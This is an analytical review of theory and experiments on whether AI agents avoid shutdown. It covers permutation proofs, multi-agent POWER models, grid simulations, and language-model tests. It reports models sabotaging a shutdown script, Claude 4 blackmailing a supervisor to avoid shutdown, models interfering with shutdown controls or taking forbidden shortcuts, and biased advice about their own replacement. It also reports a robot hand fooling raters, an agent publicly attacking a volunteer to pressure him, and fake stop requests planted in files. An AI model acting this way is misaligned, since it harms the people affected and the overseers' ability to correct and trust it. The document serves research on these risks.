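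Each recurrent state for which the agent is patient enough gives a different altered goal. If there are *n* such states, then, ignoring ties, there are at least *n* goals that make the agent prefer to carry on for every goal that makes it prefer shutdown. An agent that is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit its training therefore avoids shutdown with probability at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 75% for three recurrent states.

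The ban on negative rewards matters a lot, because without it an agent can choose shutdown both before and after the swap. If shutdown has a reward of −1 and the recurrent state −2, carrying on is worth −6 and the agent shuts down. After the swap, carrying on is worth −3 and shutting down −2, so it still shuts down. The proof also assumes that the agent can avoid shutdown simply by doing something else, so it doesn't show what the agent would give up to stop people who insisted on shutting it down.

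*The Veto Variable* describes the result as analytic rather than experimental, and notes that it replaces the idealisation of optimal behaviour with that of compatibility with training. The new idealisation is demanding because the proof treats every state as separate. On that assumption, engineers who practised shutting the machine down in the laboratory and rewarded it for complying would fix the reward for those shutdowns, but leave the reward for being switched off in a warehouse completely open, as if the machine could learn nothing about one from the other.

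The CoinRun agent went to the end of the new levels because it had learned to do so in the old ones. If it had assigned random rewards to states it had never seen, it would have had no particular reason to go there. The experiment shows that an agent can apply the wrong lesson in a new situation, but it doesn't support treating the agent's new goals as randomly drawn. Krakovna and Kramar would like future work to relax that assumption, along with their others.

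### Whether values carry over to new situations

Thorstad's main objection to permutation arguments is that an agent acts on the values it has. An agent might value being shut down more than anything else it could bring about. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but they matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this to choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He rates helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Perhaps some people have the opposite values, but he doesn't think it is just luck that he isn't one of them.

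Giving him more crimes to choose from wouldn't make him more likely to hurt the old lady. If he could also blackmail or murder her, he would prefer a crime under three-quarters of the ways of rearranging his values, up from half when robbery was the only one, but his upbringing would be the same. Thorstad argues that the same holds for a superintelligent agent with an imperfect but real ability to learn values, and that such an agent could conclude that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting itself down even if its training were far from perfect.

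This is a convincing objection to reading a count of permutations as a probability. But it doesn't show which values training will produce, and it leaves a smaller role for the count. Where training gives an agent no guidance, something else has to determine what the agent wants, and a random draw is one crude guess at the result. Suppose that an agent's willingness to be shut down carries over to 99% of new situations, and that in the rest it avoids shutdown 99% of the time. The chance that it avoids shutdown in any one situation is then about 1%, not the 99% that the count alone would suggest. Over a hundred situations, if they are independent, the chance that it avoids shutdown at least once is about 63%. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how often the willingness to be shut down carries over.

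Training failures are better evidence than permutations for expecting that number to be low. Engineers often reward something slightly different from what they want, and agents learn to exploit the difference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, which made the people rating it think it had succeeded. Goals can also generalise badly when the reward is correct. In another example from the paper, an agent had to collect keys to open boxes, and keys were scarce in training. When there were more keys than boxes, it went on collecting keys it couldn't use. The paper adds that better planning may make this second kind of failure worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

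The ball example suggests how training could produce a lack of concern for people even if goals aren't drawn at random. As long as supervisors see everything that happens in training, an agent that minds harming people and one that only minds people *seeing* it harm them behave identically and earn the same reward. In Krakovna and Kramar's terms, both goals fit the training. Punishing the harm that supervisors notice can't separate them, and Ngo and colleagues warn that it may teach an agent to misbehave more subtly. The argument requires only one dangerous goal that training can't distinguish from the intended one, and some reason to think the agent might learn it, so it doesn't depend on most goals being dangerous.

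Thorstad accepts that some errors of this kind will occur and escape detection, but he doubts they will be large enough to matter, because the known examples are mild and many involve very simple systems. A game-playing agent that hoards keys does not understand what they are for, whereas any recent language model can explain why hoarding them would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he admits was far from the best available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

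That answer is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a model would do when an act that harms someone is useful for its task. In his working paper, Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and asks anyone who predicts disaster to argue that machines will lack moral motivation. That is a fair demand, but a conversation can't show that machines will have that motivation.

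Newer evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models the same task and arranged for a shutdown to interrupt it. The three most capable models resisted at least 88% of the time. After an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. All three models had the same available actions with the same results, so the structure of the task can't explain the difference. It presumably comes from how their developers trained them, as one would expect from Thorstad's objection. But if so, one developer's training left its model far less responsive to a plain request than the other two.

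Nobody stood to be hurt in that task, so it can't show how much weight the models gave to human welfare. A 2025 experiment that Thorstad also describes comes closer to showing this. Anthropic's model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The model could surely have explained why blackmail is wrong. If it took the emails to be real, it gave the supervisor's welfare too little weight to prevent the threat.

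## Models with several agents: when one party's options are another's loss

An agent that doesn't care about people can still leave them alone if its options don't conflict with theirs. The single-agent proofs can't show whether the options conflict, so several researchers have built models that include a second party with its own desires.

Two parties' options are *rival* when one can have more only if the other has fewer, and *shared* when the same change gives both of them more. A parking space is rival, and a new bridge is shared. Rivalry doesn't require opposed goals. Suppose that a person and a machine each value every outcome independently, at random between 0 and 1. Whoever picks the best of four outcomes can expect 0.8, and anyone who has to live with another's pick can expect 0.5. (The example is made up for illustration.)

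| Who decides | Person expects | Machine expects |
|---|---|---|
| The person picks one of four outcomes for both | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The machine picks one of four outcomes for both | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Each picks from four outcomes of its own | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Each picks from nine outcomes that they opened up together | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The goals are unrelated in every row. Control is rival in the top two rows only because there is a single decision to make.

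### POWER in a game

Jacob Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner mentored, extended Turner's measure to games. Each player draws a type, which determines how much it values each outcome, and then all the players act at once. If σ is the list of everyone's strategies, player *i*'s POWER is

POWER(*i*, σ) = E[max over *a* of *f*(*t*, *a*, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here *t* is the player's type, *a* is one of its acts, and σ₋ᵢ lists everyone else's strategies. *f* is the reward the player can expect, and E is the average over its types. So a player's POWER is how well it could do by responding perfectly to the others' strategies. Someone on a project team has the most POWER when her colleagues do whatever she asks and the least when they sabotage her, even if her own abilities don't change.

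Stavrianos proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, *c*, the players' POWER adds up to at least *c*. The sum equals *c* exactly when no player could do better by changing strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium). This is because the players' actual rewards add up to *c*, and each player's POWER is at least its actual reward. It is greater if the player could do better with another strategy.

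Suppose a machine hides a copy of itself on server A or server B, and a person has time to search only one. If she finds the copy, she gets 1 and the machine gets 0. Otherwise, the machine gets 1 and she gets 0.

| What they do | Person's POWER | Machine's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The machine always uses A, and she searches at random | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
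| The machine always uses A, and she always searches B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the top row is an equilibrium. In the bottom row the machine always escapes, but she would win every time if she searched A instead.

Stavrianos takes the theorem to suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, and that one player's gain in POWER then tends to be another's loss. The first claim fits the table, but the second needs more care, because a player can't raise its own POWER by playing better. When the machine in the middle row starts choosing at random, her POWER falls from 1 to 1/2, but the machine's POWER doesn't change and it escapes no more often. One player's gain equals the other's loss only if we compare two equilibria with the same total POWER.

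The theorem also assumes a constant-sum game, which is a much stronger assumption than indifference to people. In a two-player game of this kind, the machine wants exactly what the person doesn't want. Independent random desires can't produce such a game, because the machine's values could then change while the person's stayed the same, and the sum of the two would change. So the theorem, which is the clearest proof that one party's power is another's loss, doesn't cover the agents in Gallow's results.

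When the parties share interests, both can gain POWER at once. Suppose the person and the machine have to lift a beam onto a truck, which takes both of them. Two trucks are due, and both parties want the beam on the same truck, which is equally likely to be the first or the second. Each gets 1 if the beam ends up there and 0 if it doesn't. While only one truck has arrived, each has a POWER of 1/2. When the second arrives, each has a POWER of 1, provided that the other goes to the right truck.

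If both players always go to the first truck, even when they want the beam on the second, each has a POWER of only 1/2. Neither can improve on this alone, so this is an equilibrium too. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards always have as much POWER as possible, but the beam example shows that they also need to coordinate. Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee an even spread of power either. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training a team of agents only for success at a common task can concentrate power.

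Most pairs of agents fall somewhere between these two extremes. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposes a score for how far apart players' interests are. The score is the total they would get if each got its own favourite outcome, minus the best total they can reach together. The server game scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the beam game scores 2 − 2 = 0. The post leaves open how this score relates to the scarcity of POWER in general.

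### A fast learner and a slow one

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) explored the middle ground with simulations, in a series of posts that begins with *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems*. They started with one agent moving around a grid. Its POWER was highest in cells with many others nearby. As the agent became more patient, its POWER concentrated in a few central cells. They took this as a hint that several patient agents might compete for them.

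They then added a second agent, so that one represents a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a reward function for each agent, with a chosen degree of agreement between the two.
2. Train the human agent to do as well as it can while the AI agent moves at random.
3. Freeze the human agent's policy, and train the AI agent to do as well as it can against it.
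4. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, and average what each agent earns from each pair of starting positions. This average, suitably scaled, is the agent's POWER there.

Freezing the human's policy represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed while it learns. To vary the agreement between goals, Harris and Suo gave the agents identical rewards in some share of the draws and unrelated rewards in the rest, so that share equals the correlation between their rewards. They then measured the correlation between the agents' POWER across all pairs of positions. This correlation is positive if the same positions tend to suit both agents, and negative if what suits one tends to be bad for the other.

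On a three-by-three grid, agents with identical rewards had a POWER correlation of 1. The human agent did slightly better from a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than from the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their common goal. With unrelated rewards, the POWER correlation was about −0.5, and it rose to zero only when the correlation between rewards reached about 0.2. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

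They repeated the unrelated case in a maze of 31 cells, with and without a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell. Harris and Suo report these POWER correlations:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made short-sighted agents less competitive, because both lose by standing next to each other, but it made far-sighted agents more competitive. The far-sighted AI had its highest POWER when it was two steps away from being able to shut the human in a dead-end corridor. This effect appeared fairly abruptly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9. In reply to a reader's question about negotiating tactics, Harris explained that the AI valued being *able* to trap the human more than doing it, since it would have to stand at the mouth of the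 corridor and give up its own freedom to move.

In this maze, far-sighted agents were either less competitive than short-sighted ones or equally competitive, even though patience concentrated POWER in fewer cells. This contradicts what the single-agent runs had suggested.

### Why the agents competed

Harris and Suo conclude that agents with unrelated goals tend to end up competing, and they describe this as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. How much it supports a forecast about people depends on what "unrelated" means here. Each agent gets a separate random reward for every *pair* of positions, so whenever one agent moves, the other faces a completely different set of rewards, as Harris and Suo mention in a footnote. The goals are statistically unrelated, but each agent's rewards depend strongly and arbitrarily on the other's position.

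If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and the two could share a cell, neither could affect the other. It follows from the definitions that the correlation between their POWER would be exactly zero, with their goals just as unrelated as before. People and a powerful machine would presumably fall somewhere in between, since they would use some of the same land and electricity, but neither's goals would depend on everything the other did. So it would be a mistake to treat −0.5 as an estimate for the real world.

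The result also depends on how the human's POWER is measured. Here it is what the human's old policy earns in a world that now contains a fully trained AI, not what the human could earn by adapting. People who noticed what the machine was doing might lose less. A correlation also doesn't measure how much the human loses. In the maze with shared cells, moving the short-sighted AI from one corridor cell to a junction lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653, or about 4%.

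The simulations offer little support for the threat premise. When the agents could share cells, the human was worse off if the AI had more freedom, but the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. This is closer to Bales's picture of a machine that takes what people need without aiming to control them than to a machine that defends itself. When the agents could not share cells, the AI did gain from positions that let it confine the human. The danger of shutdown was not the reason, because the simulated human had no way to switch the AI off.

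Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and they present only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. The AI behaved randomly during the human's training in the published runs, and they found in early tests that its behaviour at this stage affected the results fairly strongly.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A machine can also reduce one person's options while trying to help another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a crowded five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then measured how much the bystander's actions over three steps influenced what happened. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence than it did with an assistant that moved at random, which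 is a much milder sense of the word than a lasting inability to steer what happens.

They trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's own influence over the future and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They generated a hundred layouts for each kind.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander loses, if the assistant maximises the user's influence | Layouts where the bystander loses, if it infers the user's goal |
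|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any loss of influence, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect would presumably score about 50%. Most of the percentages are therefore unremarkable. The exception is the bottom row, where the same layouts and abilities gave 27% under one objective and 96% under the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move, so it had less reason to interfere. Whether options are rival in practice therefore depends on the assistant's objective as well as the layout.

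The freezing assistant comes closer than anything in the maze to a machine that restrains people because they are in its way. Its designers had supplied all the missing premises: the bystander could get in the way, freezing it took little effort and always worked, and the assistant's reward gave the bystander no weight. Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence, and studied 106 layouts in which the user-only version had harmed the bystander. The bystander gained influence in 52% of these layouts and its influence did not change significantly in the rest, but the user collected noticeably less reward.

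### What is missing from the grids

None of these agents can make a deal, so the simulations can't show whether bargaining would prevent a conflict. The simulations also leave out commitments, which can let an agent do better by having fewer options. A commenter on the first of Harris and Suo's posts describes a buyer and a seller who would both accept any price for a car between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer publicly and credibly binds himself to pay no more than $5,000, the seller's best reply is to accept that price. An agent on its own never gains from losing options in this way, because it can ignore any option it doesn't want.

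The option to resist could also leave a machine worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people allow a machine that can't resist them a future worth 0.9 to it, but control a machine that can resist so tightly that its future is worth only 0.5. If breaking free is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, the machine should keep the ability to resist only if an attempt would succeed more than 90% of the time. So with other people around, the tilt towards keeping options open no longer reliably predicts even which options an agent would want to keep.

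The grids also leave out production, since the agents can compete over the 31 cells but can't add any. In the earlier example, the person and the machine had four outcomes each. If the machine took hers, it could choose from eight and expect an outcome worth 0.89, while she would have to live with its choices and could expect 0.5. If working together gave each of them nine, the machine could expect 0.90 without taking anything. So even a machine that was certain to win and didn't mind harming her would do slightly better by cooperating, as long as her help more than doubled its options. In the maze, the AI doesn't depend on the human for power, repairs or anything else, so it loses no help by shutting the human in a corridor.

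Modellers can also make people's options the machine's goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective that rewards a robot for how many goals people could achieve, without any attempt to learn which goals they have. A person's power, in bits, is

log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

where *V*(*g*) is the probability that she would reach goal *g* if she pursued it. The exponent ζ is above 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each between two further outcomes, has none. The robot also prefers an even spread. If one person can reliably reach eight goals and another two, their power adds up to four bits, the same as if each could reach four, but the robot prefers the second arrangement.

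*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the same idea. A robot like this succeeds by giving people more options, so the general rivalry in the constant-sum theorem disappears. It may still take options from someone who has many to give them to someone who has few, and it still has a reason to survive. Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to make a robot follow orders and accept correction, but also protect itself from harm. These behaviors could conflict if someone ordered the robot to shut down and it predicted that people would be able to do less without it.

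## Experiments: language models told that they will be shut down

Heitzig and Potham could only predict how their robot would respond to an order to shut down. Since 2025, researchers have tested how real language models respond. They give a model a task and the tools to do it, then tell it that it is about to be switched off. Some models have interfered with the shutdown in most runs, and others almost never have. The researchers decided how certain the shutdown was, how easy it was to resist, and what the model still had to finish, so a high rate of resistance may reflect those decisions as much as any goal the model has.

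### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In the test already mentioned, Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research had a model work through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model was warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

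Thorstad puts the rates for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, at 88% to 95%. A plain instruction to allow shutdown was far less effective on Grok 4 than on the other two. Grok 4's rate only fell from 72% to 67% when the instruction also explained that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but it fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". In Palisade's first trials, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and in 7 of 100 with one, while Claude and Gemini models almost always followed the rules.

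This test supplied the threat premise, because the message announced the shutdown. It also supplied most of the cost premise, because the script was within the model's reach and a failed attempt would leave the model no worse off than complying. The researchers had told the model to finish the problems. In the inequality (*p* − *r*)(*V* − *S*) > *c*, *p* is 1 and *c* is close to 0, so a model that values finishing them has a reason to resist even if it expects to succeed only occasionally. The indifference premise played no part because nobody was at risk.

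### The same test with clearer instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they built a similar test in which a model that complied lost the chance to hand in its answers. They scored models more strictly than Palisade did, counting anything other than running the command immediately as a failure, even pausing to save work.

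| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow any shutdown | 84% |
| Put shutdown before everything else, and keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

The clearest instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, over 500 runs. The researchers didn't test Grok 4.

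The bottom row is good evidence against a strong wish to keep running, since a model with that wish would have as much reason to resist after finishing the task as before. The warning about replacement is harder to interpret. The researchers meant it to provoke any survival instinct, but Thorstad describes it as giving the model a *reason* for the shutdown. A successor can also continue the work, which raised the value of being shut down from 0 to 0.9 in the earlier example of a program that wanted a disease cured. So a model that cares about its work may find replacement easier to accept than shutdown without a successor.

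In a third of Gemini's failures under the original instructions, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. That share was 89% among the rarer failures after an instruction to allow shutdown. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might assume that the real puzzle is to get around the warning.

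A model that doesn't resist in any of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. The wording of the instructions also matters a great deal. Some resistance remained under Palisade's clarified instructions, and when Google DeepMind tried them in its version of the test, they worked less well than the instructions Google DeepMind had written.

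### A threat in the company emails

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models a stronger reason to resist and an opportunity to harm someone. In their experiment with fictional emails, described earlier, Claude 4 blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate of blackmail, at 96%. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* adds that most of the models tested showed some blackmail, corporate spying or similar conduct when the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options.

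Here too the shutdown was all but certain and the attempt took almost no effort. If the threat failed, the supervisor would go ahead with the shutdown as planned. But this time Claude's concern for people could have stopped it. In the earlier model of resisting and complying, with *h* = 1 and *c* = 0, the agent resists only if *w*, its loss from harming people, is below *q*(1 − *s*). If Claude gave blackmail a one in five chance of working and put no value on being shut down, then its loss from harming the supervisor was less than a fifth of the value it put on its unhindered future. That inference holds only if Claude believed the emails and weighed its options in roughly this way.

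A commenter on Google DeepMind's post notes that models in this experiment seemed to resist even when nobody had given them a specific goal. If so, an unfinished assignment can't fully explain the resistance. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, also reported that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real. That makes it less likely that they were only playing along with an obvious test, though a model acting out a story might also write that the story is real.

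### Four explanations for the same act

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that worrying behaviour by a model often has a benign explanation, such as a misunderstanding or conflicting instructions. To learn why a model resisted shutdown, an experimenter has to change one feature of the situation at a time.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model is pursuing its task | Resistance stops once the task is finished or cancelled |
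| Its instructions conflict | Resistance stops once it knows which instruction comes first |
| It is imitating stories about AI | Different stories in training change its behaviour, though the incentives stay the same |
| It has a settled preference for continuing | It resists after finishing, against clear orders, and gives up some of its task to stay on |

The Google DeepMind results favour the explanations in the top two rows, which are compatible. A model may resist shutdown to finish its task because nobody has said that shutdown comes first. Palisade's researchers also think the models were mainly trying to complete the task.

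In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied such features systematically. They gave ten models seven office-style computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, the model had to submit analyses before the company retired the machine the model was working on, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown controls. Shortcuts in other jobs included taking another team's budget and overriding a maintenance pause. Across 1,680 runs, the models took the shortcut 5.1% of the time. The rates below combine all seven jobs, and some are calculated from differences the paper reports.

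| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Rules vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The models took the allowed shortcut far more often when it helped with the job, which supports the idea that they acted for the sake of the task. Emphasising that success was critical had no effect. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, which suggests that Lynch and colleagues' removal of gentler options probably contributed to the high rates they reported. Even with that route blocked, the models did not take the shortcut in most runs. In one budget job, GPT-5.5 reported that it was short of funds and left the work unfinished.

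Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to detect a preference for survival by looking for inconsistent advice. They showed each of 23 models the same performance figures twice, telling it once that it was the system in use and once that it was the proposed replacement. A model counted as biased if it recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, and replacing it when it was the new one. Thirteen models did this in more than 40% of the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%.

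A model that answered by coin toss would score 25%, but it would make the reverse mistake equally often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that mistake extremely rare. So a better explanation than noise is that the models argued for whichever side they had to represent. A model playing the replacement isn't avoiding shutdown, yet its preference for itself in that role still counts towards the score. The test does show that a model may give biased advice about its own retirement, which matters if people rely on that advice, but it doesn't distinguish self-preservation from arguing for an assigned side.

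Anthropic favours imitation as the explanation for the blackmail. It considered whether its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that most of the behaviour came from the *pre-trained* model, meaning the model after it had learned to predict text. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) describes the suspected source as internet text, including science fiction, that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. In one Anthropic experiment, training on documents about the values it wants Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of this material resembled the test. This shows that stories affect the behaviour but not that they caused it, because good examples might also restrain a model that had resisted for some other reason.

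### Thorstad's cautions and a reply

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations and probably will in future. He gives four reasons why Schlatter and colleagues' results don't support a forecast that AI systems would resist shutdown when their acts would lead to an existential catastrophe:

1. The task involved no catastrophe, or even any significant harm.
2. It was one study of one task.
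3. The problem lay largely with Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky.
4. Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance it found by making the instructions clearer.

The point about harm is the most important. The email experiment partly answers it, although blackmail is much less harmful than a catastrophe. The third and fourth points fit together less well than they seem to. Google DeepMind's experiment didn't include Grok 4, so it can't show that clearer instructions would have made the most resistant model comply. And before Palisade added any instruction to comply, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did.

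A commenter on the Google DeepMind post replies that a model that resists because shutdown would interrupt its task is doing what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Each new copy could work out again, for each new goal, that staying on is useful. A clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and people can't write an instruction against every harmful act that might prove useful.

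One of the researchers answered that a goal a model takes from its instructions differs greatly from one it carries between situations. If people can set the goal in plain language, they can also set limits on it. This is a good answer as long as models give those limits priority, as most did in these tests. Both sides accept that a model may recognize that staying on is useful. They disagree about how reliably training will make it give more weight to what people have told it than to staying on.

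### Current models

By October 2026, the leading models resisted much less often, at least when they could confirm who was asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into records of models working on programming tasks, then asked each of seven models to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on three sets of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply at most 0.3% of the time on each set.

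The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the highest overall rate. The right-hand column shows how often a model wrongly stopped because of a fake request hidden in a file it was reading.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
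| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's 23% looks less alarming alongside the columns on either side, which together suggest that the model was often unsure whether the message came from anyone with the right to stop it. A stranger could easily disable a machine that obeyed every such message, just as a toddler could stop the driverless car by pressing its button.

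Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. On the set drawn from real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. These were under 1% of all responses on the set, and in some of the failures the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. The most common reason the models gave there was that the task came first. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that told it to stop at once as a reason to hurry and finish.

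On all three sets, the models complied most often when the message said that another team had cancelled the task. This is weak evidence that the models were pursuing the task rather than acting on a settled preference for continuing, because the cancellation message didn't mention shutting anything down.

Resisting was even easier here than in the maths test, because a model only had to reply that it would carry on. The software blocked any further work it attempted. The test also began when the shutdown request arrived, so a model that had persuaded its operators never to send one would score as perfectly obedient, as Biyani and colleagues point out.

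Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the email test. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than a low rate of misconduct on a new test would be, because a model can learn to pass a well-known test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on situations like the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The content of the training also matters. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the test, its misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to 3% when the examples included the reasons for behaving well.

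Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, found no new concerning alignment properties in that model and rated the more capable Fable 5 a very low alignment risk. But the company acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

Researchers have kept looking for such situations. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) searched for serious misconduct in simulations with models from six developers. UK AISI cautions that searches of this kind don't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Anthropic also describes a case outside tests, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent did this because he was in the way of its task, not because anyone was about to switch it off.

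### Why these rates don't measure the tilt

The proofs draw agents' desires at random, but none of these experiments does. Developers train their models on much of the same text and teach them all to follow instructions, and the experimenters chose tasks that a shutdown would interrupt. Running o3 a hundred times produces a hundred responses from one trained system, not from a hundred agents with independently drawn desires. Neither a rate of 90% nor a rate of 0% would therefore confirm or refute a predicted tilt of 75%.

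Assigning goals at random wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose an experimenter told a model to pursue, in turn, each of the 24 rankings of four end states from the earlier example. A perfectly obedient model would avoid shutdown in 75% of them, but that figure would come from the experimenter's list, and the experimenter would learn only that the model follows rankings.

Experiments can show whether a model notices that shutdown would obstruct a particular goal, and whether it acts on this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that evidence of a model acting for the sake of one task doesn't establish that very different final goals would lead to the same behaviour. Experiments can also show what desires training actually produces, which matters more for forecasting how real machines will behave than what desires chosen at random would lead to. So far, experiments have mostly tested goals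 that the experimenters supplied. Biyani and colleagues suggest running their test on models deliberately trained to have bad goals, and on models told to pursue goals of their own choosing, since either kind might be less likely to stop.
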